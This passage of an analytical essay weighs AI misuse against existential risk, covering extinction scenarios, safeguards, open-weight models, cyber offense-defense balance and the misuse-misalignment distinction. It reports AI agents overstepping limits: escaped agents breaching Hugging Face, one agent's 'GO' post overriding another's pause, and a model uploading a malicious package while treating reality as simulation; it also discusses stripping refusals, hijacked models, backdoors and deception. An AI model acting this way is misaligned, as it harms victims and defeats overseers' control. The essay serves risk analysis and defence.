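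Nielsen also replies to the claim that hardly anyone wants the world to end by arguing that many people want power over others, and that competition for it could lead them to develop weapons they hope never to use. Ord likewise suggests that a terrorist group or rogue state might build a world-ending weapon for extortion or deterrence. Thorstad answers that states already have a much more targeted deterrent in nuclear weapons, and that a prediction this serious needs more than a sentence of support. His point about deterrence applies better to nuclear powers than to groups without nuclear weapons, but those groups are also the least able to build a world-ending weapon.

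There is also little evidence that small groups are becoming more destructive. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias, says that its writer has yet to see a data series showing them doing more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. Figures from the recent cyber campaigns might eventually provide one for hacking, but they would measure break-ins or money, and either could rise for decades without providing any evidence about extinction.

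Thorstad's criticism that Ord's argument is thin doesn't show that the risk is low. He refers to a sceptical expert consensus, but in this post he supports it mainly with two papers. On natural pandemics, he asks whether 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include one existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes objects in a comment that the relevant comparison is 10,000 different pandemics, some of them far deadlier.

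Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to assume before seeing detailed evidence. Thorstad thinks most events have a negligible chance of ending humanity, so he wants detailed evidence before he accepts a much higher probability. Nielsen thinks the technologies we haven't yet discovered could include very dangerous ones, so he is willing to act on rough arguments. He admits that neither he nor a sceptical acquaintance could prove their instincts about this.

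### Could anyone kill everybody?

In 2025 three RAND researchers tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat to humans. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, wrote about it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team looked for a counterexample in three areas. They asked only whether an attempt to cause human extinction could succeed, and didn't count the collapse of society as success.

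| Method | What the team concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Firing all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the species. |
| Engineered disease | A combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, but something would still have to kill the communities that isolated themselves. |
| Changing the climate | Carbon dioxide would not be enough. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, if someone made them without being stopped. |

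Humans are hard to wipe out because there are so many of them in so many places. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The RAND team found two methods that might cause extinction, but its results suggest that either would require a long and deliberate effort.

Vermeer lists four things an AI system would need to do to cause human extinction: have extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. In delegated misuse, a human principal could supply the objective, so the system would not need to develop it by itself. The principal might also provide money, a laboratory or a few loyal accomplices.

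Somebody or something would still have to pursue the survivors after the factories, power stations and data centres had stopped working. This last requirement may be the hardest for a human plot to meet. A cult whose members were dying of their own disease could hardly do it. Agents could take over the pursuit only if they had robots and a power supply that didn't depend on people. A system that could manage all this would be far more capable than anything involved in the 2026 attacks.

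*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND's team used the wrong threshold, because a conqueror doesn't need to kill everybody. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's roughly nine million inhabitants. Once an AI system, or a group of people using one, controlled the world, it could cause extinction at any speed. The reply also points out that RAND gave no reason why an advanced system would limit itself to three methods.

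One reader responded that the Observatory should have given a concrete example of another method. The Dutch surrender also shows how quickly a country can lose control of its territory, but the Netherlands was free again five years later. Misuse would be existential by this route only if the people in charge stayed in charge permanently or killed everyone they ruled.

### Permanent rule, war and decay

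A permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because it could destroy humanity's long-term potential. RAND's question doesn't cover this possibility. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024), a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, covers it along with two other routes. The table gives Martin's judgements of how plausible each route is and how likely it would be to end in existential catastrophe if it happened.

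| Route | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| War made more likely or more destructive by AI | Moderate | High |
| Totalitarian rule over most or all of humanity | Low | Moderate to high |
| Decay that leaves society fragile | High | Moderate to low |

Martin says that his scores rest on intuition and are meant to show which scenarios deserve more study. He started from a 2019 survey of researchers, whose median confidence in their own estimates was only two out of seven.

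He also uses "misuse" broadly, for any catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions about AI. In his main war scenario, the United States and China compete over Taiwan and advanced AI until China invades, and both sides have weapons worse than today's nuclear arsenals. This scenario has little to do with criminals running agents. He ranks war first among his concerns because wars have often turned new technologies to destructive use and because some of the weapons, such as AI-assisted pathogens and cyberweapons, seem feasible soon.

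Misuse by a smaller group could start a conflict between states, for example if a government mistook a criminal attack on its military networks for the start of a war. Bostrom describes how much worse such a crisis would be if technology gave a large advantage to whoever struck first, since each side would fear waiting. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* suggests that automating military command might sometimes make decisions more careful, although it could also speed up escalation. If RAND is right that nuclear war would leave survivors, a war would probably need some other weapon to cause extinction directly. It could still be an existential catastrophe if the survivors never rebuilt.

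Attempts to prevent misuse could also lead to totalitarian rule. Bostrom concludes that a general defence against weapons of mass destruction that are easy to make would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. One of Martin's scenarios begins with surveillance that is necessary to stop rogue actors, and then expands until it can't be removed. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on possible AI disasters, raises a related worry about restricting advanced AI to a select few. Its writer would not want to live under a small, unelected group even if everyone were materially well off.

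Martin thinks totalitarian states are rare and that a modest increase in authoritarianism is more likely than a permanent world dictatorship. To create such a dictatorship, a government would have to extend its control over every rival and then hold it through every change of leader. But this route to catastrophe doesn't require a new kind of weapon, and it could begin with a response to attacks that killed only a small part of the population.

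Decay includes unemployment, addiction to artificial companions, misinformation and infrastructure failures. In one of Martin's stories, a hacker collective backed by a rogue state releases an adaptive computer virus into an enemy country's financial system. The virus spreads through connected AI systems around the world, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services. Experts then slowly repair or replace what failed. Martin presents this as a global catastrophe from which the world recovers, which fits his view that decay usually has no obvious path to existential catastrophe.

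He makes an exception for dangerous weapons technology. If cheap pathogens or drones spread everywhere and defences didn't keep up, small groups could keep attacking society indefinitely. The world would then be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense. Even if the risk of an unrecoverable disaster were low in any one year, the cumulative risk would become high if the vulnerability never ended.

### Harms that accumulate or strike together

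Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) offers the most developed account of how smaller harms could have an existential result. It distinguishes decisive risks, in which one enormous event ends or permanently cripples civilisation, from accumulative ones. In the accumulative case, many lesser disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, and then a further shock, perhaps one that a healthier society would have survived, causes an irreversible collapse.

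She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks. Small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Fake evidence is so common that people can't agree on basic facts. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Misuse causes some of these problems, ordinary business decisions or state policy cause others, and each problem makes the rest harder to deal with.

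A simple calculation shows why overlapping attacks could matter more than you would expect from their number. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each major attack disrupts a country for a month, attacks begin at random times, and the country can cope with up to four disruptions at once.

| Attacks a year | Length of each disruption | Average number under way | Share of the time with five or more under way |
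|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | One month | 1 | 0.4% |
| 12 | Two months | 2 | 5% |
| 48 | One month | 4 | 37% |

Quadrupling the number of attacks makes an overload about 100 times as common. Slower repairs, the loss of resilience that Kasirzadeh describes, also make overloads much more common. Attacks by agents may cluster even more than this, because many attackers can exploit the same newly published flaw on the same day.

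The possibility that many separate crimes could add up to a catastrophe is the best reason to think that ordinary crime could matter for existential risk. It also weakens the objection that few people want humanity to end, since nobody in this scenario has to want that. Bostrom describes a similar danger in which many people each have an incentive to do slightly damaging things, as with the emissions that warm the climate. A ransomware gang wants money, and may not consider how many other gangs are attacking hospitals at the same time.

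In the calculation, though, the overloaded country recovers after the disruptions end. Kasirzadeh's argument depends on a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible, and she leaves locating such thresholds to other work. Judging by history, that point may be a long way off. The great bubonic plagues killed 25 to 50% of people in the regions they struck, and even Ord, who takes these risks seriously, accepts that civilisation there faltered and then recovered.

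Medieval Europe didn't depend on electricity, international supply chains or a handful of software companies, so its survival is imperfect evidence that modern societies would survive. But modern societies have vaccines, stored knowledge and much more wealth to rebuild with. Kasirzadeh's scenario shows how scaled misuse could contribute to an existential catastrophe even if no single attack is existential, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely that is. To estimate this, researchers would have to measure how quickly hospitals, power grids and payment systems recover from repeated attacks, and whether each recovery takes longer than the last.

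## Can safeguards and defence keep pace with scaled misuse?

Whether repeated attacks wear a society down depends on how many succeed and how quickly people repair the damage. AI developers can prevent some attacks by controlling who uses their models and for what. Other defences, such as software updates, bank checks and the screening of DNA orders, work regardless of which model the attacker used. Restricting access to the most capable models helps for only a few months before similar abilities become available elsewhere, so the outcome depends heavily on how defenders use that time.

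### When every task looks ordinary

Refusal works best when the request itself reveals the harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that requests often don't. A phishing attacker and a marketer might both look up a company's employees, read their public posts and write a persuasive email. The harm comes from how these tasks are combined, so a model given only one of them can't distinguish an attack from marketing. They conclude that refusals will always be a brittle defence, although they do deter some casual wrongdoers.

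This argument applies better to people who use a model one task at a time than to people who delegate. An agent ordered to break into a hospital and hold its records for ransom is given the whole plan. A principal who hides the plan by splitting it up has to keep track of the pieces and assemble the results, which is part of the work he wanted to hand over. Software can do some of that work, so the need to split a project slows misuse but doesn't prevent it.

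Monitoring can connect tasks that look harmless separately. A company that hosts a model can compare an account's requests over days or weeks and notice that they all concern one target. Anthropic's reports on the 2025 espionage campaign and the dating-app studio show that a developer can reconstruct much of an operation from its own records, though the spies still breached several organisations.

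Monitoring is difficult because attackers are rare. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of a company's million customers are planning attacks, and that its monitoring flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people, so only about 8% of flagged accounts will belong to attackers. Staff would have to investigate before banning anyone, and many of the innocent people would probably be security professionals whose work resembles an attack. The company also can't see what its customers do with other companies' models.

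Identity checks make a ban harder to evade, because a banned customer needs a new identity as well as a new account. They also let a company allow riskier work for people with a good reason to do it. But they don't establish what a customer intends. A model could judge intentions better with more information about its users, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that giving it extensive personal data would create a new risk of leaks.

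Staged access means releasing a model to a small group first and to others later. It doesn't depend on recognising harmful requests, because people outside the group can't make any. Under Project Glasswing, for example, a small group of large American technology firms got early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their software. The advantage lasts until outsiders can use a model about as good.

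### Open weights, stolen access and rival companies

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most of these safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explained that the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and that people with the weights can often easily undo its refusal training. Refusals barely hindered AISI's own tests.

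The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but estimates of the lag vary with what researchers measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. It used a separate index of cyber skills for an October estimate listed on its *Open-weight models* page.

| What researchers measured | Published | How far open-weight models trailed |
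|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months on average since January |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network (AISI) | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber ability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. It warned that the narrowing doesn't show whether open models will soon match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a joint British and American evaluation found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but still far behind the leading American models.

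The true delay may also be longer than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. According to the analysis, however, private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the people who run them may use outside hosting services that make open models perform worse.

Once an open model can do a job, it may do it more cheaply. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. (V4-Pro also got less far, so the cheapest run was not the best value for every attacker.)

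Attackers can also steal access to models they couldn't buy or don't want to pay for. Researchers at the security company Symantec set up a fake AI service that looked unprotected and recorded what strangers tried to do with it. In the summer of 2026 they captured the instructions for an agent that runs on hijacked models and can take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the victim pays for the computing, while the attacker stays anonymous and avoids account bans. The fake service didn't run the attacker's tools, so the instructions show what the agent was designed to do but not how well it worked.

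Criminals also sell stolen access to AI models. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* describes advertisements for it on Russian- and Chinese-language markets at $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. A thief who takes over an approved customer's account avoids the identity check because the customer has already passed it. But stolen access doesn't last as reliably as a downloaded model, since the customer may notice the bill and the provider can cancel the account.

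A company's restrictions also lose much of their value when a rival releases a similar model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that another developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks in AISI's April tests, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That model was GPT-5.5, and AISI took its results as a sign that recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Rivals may have weaker safeguards or none, and *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that some developers leave them out to preserve a model's quality.

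Restrictions might still stop ordinary attackers, who lack the expertise to get good results from a weaker model. *Restricting the Model* considers this objection to its own argument. In its experiments, a model scored nine out of nine with carefully designed supporting software and zero out of nine when working autonomously. The paper replies that serious criminal groups and states can build such software, and that others can use it once somebody publishes it. The spread of Cairn, the free program behind several of the 2026 campaigns, supports this reply.

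### What a few months can buy

AISI calls the delay before open models catch up "preparation time". A well-staffed software company can use it very productively. After Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers and users don't yet know about.)

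Comparing companies gives better evidence. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used data on all publicly disclosed software flaws to study the firms in Project Glasswing. These firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds.

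That last figure reflects a rise in the number of disclosed flaws, since the number of exploited flaws did not change. If attackers exploit three flaws out of 100 one year and three out of 300 the next, the share falls by two-thirds but the number stays the same. The study is good evidence that finding and disclosing many more flaws didn't give attackers more to exploit, but it doesn't show that attacks became rarer. Chinese and Russian firms also differ from large American ones in many ways besides access to one model.

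Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should not rely on restricting AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight Institute, they compare such restrictions with nuclear non-proliferation, which depends on enriched uranium being hard to obtain. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, so they expect restrictions to gain a few months at most. They think stricter enforcement would require ever more control over research and publication. They favour resilience, meaning the ability of hospitals, companies and governments to withstand attacks from any source.

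They do accept that early testing could give defenders useful time, so the disagreement is partly about who needs that time. Four months was enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of bugs, but a small hospital might take that long just to get approval to replace one old machine.

### When more effort favours the defender

If AI helps attackers and defenders equally, it might seem that neither side gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show why this can be wrong. Their model assumes that a program has *N* flaws, that the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, and that the two sides search independently. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. As long as neither side finds more than *N* flaws, the attacker can expect to have this many left to use:

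usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

The fraction (N − D) ÷ N is the chance that the defender missed a given flaw. The middle column below shows the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides find the same number. The right-hand column changes one of Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumptions so that only 70% of the flaws the defender finds get fixed on a typical victim's computer.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every fix reaches the victim | Usable flaws if 70% of fixes do |
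|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 33 |
| 90 | 9 | 33 |
| 100 | 0 | 30 |

With perfect fixing, more effort helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. After the halfway point, it helps the defender, who starts to run out of flaws to fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive". They also find it in simple models of ground invasions, where a defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to cover the whole border.

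They give conditions that together guarantee the pattern. Attackers must have gaps to exploit when investment is low, and defenders must eventually be able to cover every point of attack. Full cover at a point must stop an attack there, and an attack must fail overall if it fails at every point. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because a ship can't cover the whole sky with interceptors that never miss or collide.

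AI may bring defenders to the halfway point sooner. If attackers and defenders use the same few models, they may find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours the defender. Defenders can also examine their own code and settings, which outsiders often can't see. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have found bugs on a superhuman scale for years, and that these tools became mainly defensive even though anyone could download them. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites.

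Tests suggest that AI can do a lot of this defensive work. The October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and fixed 61%. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested agents that attacked and defended computers in live contests. When a defence counted only if it kept the service running, the success rates of attack and defence did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This is some evidence against the view that attackers always have a large advantage, though it doesn't prove the two sides were equal.

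In the model, nobody adds new flaws during the search. But programmers add them all the time, and the 2025 safety report warns that AI coding assistants can introduce more. Defenders will reach the favourable part of the curve only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.

### Fixes that don't reach the victim

The right-hand column of the table barely improves at high levels of effort, because finding every flaw doesn't protect a victim who hasn't installed the fixes. A company that runs software on its own servers can fix a flaw once for everyone, but when the software runs on customers' computers, each customer has to install the update.

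Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program may reveal the flaw. Exploiting a flaw found this way used to require scarce expertise. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn a flaw in Firefox into a working attack, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts costing about $4,000, and both attacks worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's protections. Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview later produced eight working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes and eight from 21 Windows fixes. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could produce attacks from Firefox fixes before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

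Suppose half of the remaining unprotected computers install an update in every period of a given length. The share still exposed when an attack appears is:

share exposed = 0.5 ^ (days until the attack ÷ days for half to update)

| Time for half to update | Exposed if the attack takes 30 days to appear | Exposed if it takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 2% | 76% |
| 30 days | 50% | 95% |

Quick updating protects people very well against slow attackers, but much less against attackers who need only two days. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months, partly to protect people who update late, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). That precaution protects them less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix.

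Nicholas Butts, Microsoft's director of AI and cybersecurity policy, told NDTV that many systems go without updates for years and that attackers still get in through old flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies "will be at real risk", and note that attackers can use a new model immediately, while organisations are slow to adopt one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that defenders in critical sectors lack standard ways to check that an AI tool is reliable, while attackers have little need for such checks.

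Open-weight models are useful to defenders with little money or strict privacy rules. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's escaped agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Delangue is probably right about companies with security engineers, such as Hugging Face.

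Neglected organisations may get some indirect help. Mosk found that as Glasswing firms discovered more of their own flaws, independent researchers who sell their findings reported about half as many flaws in those firms' code and more in other firms' code. But these researchers go where someone pays for their reports, which is one reason Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to extend rewards beyond technology companies' products. They admit that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly.

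### Fraud and biology

Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and attacks with pathogens to future work, and neither fits their model of software flaws very well.

| | Cyberattacks | Fraud | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fix | Update the software | Check identities and delay suspicious payments | Screen orders; make vaccines and treatments |
| How far one fix spreads | To every computer that installs it | To every customer of a bank that adopts it | Screening covers a supplier's orders; each person needs their own vaccine |
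| What remains exposed | Old and neglected systems | People who approve the payment themselves | Anyone infected before protection arrives |

Fraudsters can keep inventing new stories, so defenders will always have more to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend stopping phishing with email filters, safer browsers and training. The German phishing trial gives reason to doubt the filters, since the university's filter caught almost nothing. Checks on payments look more promising, because the money still has to reach an account the criminals control, however good the story is. Banks can also test a new check on some customers before introducing it for everyone, and a mistake usually costs money, which may be recoverable.

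Defenders against a pathogen may not get a chance to learn from their mistakes. They have to develop, manufacture and deliver vaccines and treatments while the disease spreads and kills people. Even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, making and delivering it would still take time. Vaccinating everyone before an attack would be harder still if nobody knew which pathogen to expect.

A biological attacker also has to do slow physical work, which gives defenders opportunities they don't have against a hacker. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening DNA orders better, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. Experts in the 2025 forecasting survey thought compulsory DNA screening and protection against jailbreaks would together cancel most of the extra risk from AI that helped non-experts make a virus.

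Releasing a model's weights is riskier in biology than in cybersecurity. Nobody can recall an open model that turns out to help attackers more than expected. Companies can still fix the software flaws it finds, but there may be no equivalent repair if it helps someone make a pathogen. AISI's estimates of the delay cover only cyber abilities, and it warns against applying them to anything else, so it isn't clear how long defenders would have to prepare for biological misuse.

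### Measuring who is gaining

Counting reported attacks can't show whether attackers or defenders are gaining. The 2026 safety report notes that an increase may reflect better detection as well as more attacks. For cybersecurity, researchers could instead follow a random sample of organisations, including small hospitals and schools, and regularly inspect their systems for undetected break-ins. They could also record how long each organisation takes to install a fix and how long attackers take to exploit the flaw. If attackers' times keep falling faster than organisations' times, attackers are gaining, even if the largest technology companies are safer than ever.

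A study like Mosk's would be more informative if it covered hospitals or local governments, with some receiving AI tools and help to use them a few months before others. Researchers could compare break-ins, interrupted services and repair costs between the two groups. The number of flaws each group found would matter less, because a hospital can find hundreds and fix few of them.

Banks could publish how many fraudulent payments criminals attempt, how many go through and how much money victims get back. More attempts with steady losses would suggest that defences are keeping up. Biological attacks are too rare to count, so researchers would have to test the defences directly. For example, authorised testers could place suspicious but harmless DNA orders and record how many the suppliers stop. Health agencies could run drills to measure how many days pass between the first cases of an unfamiliar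 disease and the first doses of a treatment.

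## Is misuse through agents distinct from misalignment?

Many of the defences that stop a criminal's agent would also stop an agent that attacked without orders. Updating a server protects it against both, and a hospital can restore its records from a backup without knowing who started the attack. Treating misuse and misalignment as separate risks may therefore be a mistake.

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a 2024 talk based on research he did at OpenAI, Richard Ngo argues that when a person tells an agent to do something harmful, the result looks much like an agent doing the same thing unprompted, "except for the very first bit". He offers the argument as a provocation, but events in 2026 support parts of it.

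### Ngo's case for a single category

Ngo thinks that people who try hard to prevent misuse will do much of the work needed to prevent misalignment. A company can use many of the same tools to monitor users' requests for misuse and its AI systems' actions for misalignment.

Some evidence for this comes from four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The exercises had fictional targets, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic later tested its cyber classifiers, the filters meant to stop customers from using one of its released models to hack. The classifiers would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, even though no customer was involved.

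Ngo draws a similar comparison between backdoors and deception. A backdoor is behaviour that someone secretly trains into a model to appear in response to a particular input. A deceptive model might behave well for months, then switch to a different plan. In both cases, researchers have to find the inputs that would radically change what the model does.

Jailbreaks also have a counterpart between AI systems, since one can send another a message that leads it to do harm. This happened in July 2026 among the escaped OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because running code on Hugging Face's system seemed unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and carried on. A person with access to the agents' message board could presumably have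 written the same post.

Ngo argues that "misuse" and "misalignment" each cover threats that need very different policy responses. If terrorists might use open-weight models to build biological weapons, that is a reason to restrict such models. But he thinks states probably build most of the worst biological weapons, and states will have powerful AI whatever the rules on open models. Someone worried mainly about states might want more open models, to help everyone else defend themselves. Similarly, a misaligned system on a lone server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a major military uses everywhere.

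Ngo proposes thinking about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that are trying to grab power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations would qualify. He thinks it makes no difference to most technical and policy work whether the humans or the AIs are in charge, or whether anyone knows which. He considers a coalition's size more important, because people who worry about small coalitions tend to fear AI spreading too widely, while people who worry about large ones fear it concentrating in too few hands. He hopes a shared category will stop these two camps from splitting the field of AI safety.

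Hugging Face's experience supports his point that it isn't necessary to know who is in charge. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model the agent ran on. OpenAI publicly identified its own models five days later. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack without knowing whether a criminal was behind it.

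The coalition proposal has gaps, though. Someone who releases a disease out of hatred isn't trying to gain power, so Ngo's definition seems to leave out some of the most dangerous people. "Illegitimately" is also hard to apply in the cases that matter most, such as a government using agents against its opponents under laws it wrote for the purpose.

### Disasters that need a person and a faulty system

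In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) argues that some disasters would result from both a person's choice and an AI system's values. She starts from three common categories of disaster. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, the people in power didn't want it, but it happened through error.

Her example is a man deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His business will thrive if he buys it and struggle if he doesn't. He suspects that if people keep buying such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as people who expect catastrophic climate change still run companies that use petrol vehicles. The systems' only goal turns out to be that certain businesses nominally succeed, and they eventually use all the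 resources in the universe to achieve it.

The AI's values win, so this looks like misalignment. But it happened only because people like the owner knowingly chose it, which sounds like misuse to Grace. For the legislators who left the decision to the owner, it may have been an accident. She thinks this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, and that it makes little sense to attribute the result to one party's values.

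The owner accepts the bad outcome without wanting it, so he doesn't quite fit the definition of misuse that Grace starts from, but he does fit one that includes knowingly risked harm. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post, argues that people like him matter because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Calling this misuse suggests a supervillain, and calling it an accident suggests that nobody could have seen it coming.

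Grace shows convincingly that one disaster can be both misuse and misalignment, but they are still worth telling apart because fixing either could prevent the next disaster. In Grace's example, a law could have stopped the purchase, or better training could have produced a system whose goals matched its owner's.

### Why keep the distinction?

Solving misalignment can make misuse worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that people can't carry out a catastrophic plan with a powerful AI system unless the system is aligned enough to follow it. The paper treats this as a tradeoff that depends on circumstances and needs empirical study, and it doesn't claim that the tradeoff is inescapable.

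Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest people give agents 1,000 tasks and criminals give them 10. The agents do something harmful that nobody asked for in 2% of the honest tasks and succeed in half of the criminal ones. More faithful agents do unrequested harm in only 0.2% of the honest tasks but succeed in 90% of the criminal ones. The table also shows what happens if criminals give agents 100 tasks.

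| Agents | Criminal tasks | Harmful acts nobody asked for | Successful crimes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less faithful | 10 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| More faithful | 10 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Less faithful | 100 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| More faithful | 100 | 2 | 90 | 92 |

Making agents more faithful cuts the total by more than half when criminals are rare and raises it by nearly a third when they are common. Crime rises in both cases, which a developer who counted only the total would miss.

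Developers try to avoid this tradeoff by training models to refuse harmful requests. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, an older forum post, argues that deliberate misuse is the greater danger and that solving it would almost certainly solve unintended harm too, because an AI system able to resist a cunning person's harmful orders would also avoid harm that its user never wanted. One reader replied that this combines the task of stopping a system from seeking power, whoever commands it, with the task of stopping people with bad intentions from commanding it.

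The safeguards differ accordingly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends blocking malicious people's access to dangerous abilities as the main protection against misuse. For misalignment, it recommends finding out why a system acts as it does and securing the environments in which it acts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also treats malicious users and misaligned actions as two pathways to harm. Its safeguards against malicious users include stricter refusals for suspicious accounts. Those refusals could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was the agents' only user.

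The threat of prison may deter a criminal, but not an AI agent. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It turned out that nobody had planned a theft. Courts could still penalise a company whose agents cause harm, and that prospect might make developers more careful. But they would be punishing carelessness, which requires different laws and proof from punishing extortion.

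Investigators also need different evidence to establish what an agent was trying to do. In July 2026, Anthropic described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. Its researchers later studied the most serious one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. They restarted the model from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the setting was real, the model was more willing to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

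Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and now calls this misalignment. The new evidence was all about the model, and the testers' intentions were the same under the old and new descriptions. By contrast, to convict an extortionist who used a model, a prosecutor needs his instructions and bank records, and can largely ignore what the model believed.

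### An agent that obeys a criminal, and one that goes further

In the simplest case, a man orders an agent to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom, and the agent complies. The agent is aligned with his intentions, and the attack is misuse. If he used a commercial model that its developer had trained to refuse such work, the agent has also departed from the developer's intentions. Carlsmith defines misalignment by what a system's designers intended, so the attack could also count as misaligned if the problem lies in the model's objectives.

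But suppose the man downloaded an open-weight model and trained away its refusals. He is now one of its designers, and the agent is aligned again if judged by his intentions, though the hospital suffers the same attack. Society wants people to leave hospitals alone, so by that standard the agent is misaligned in both versions.

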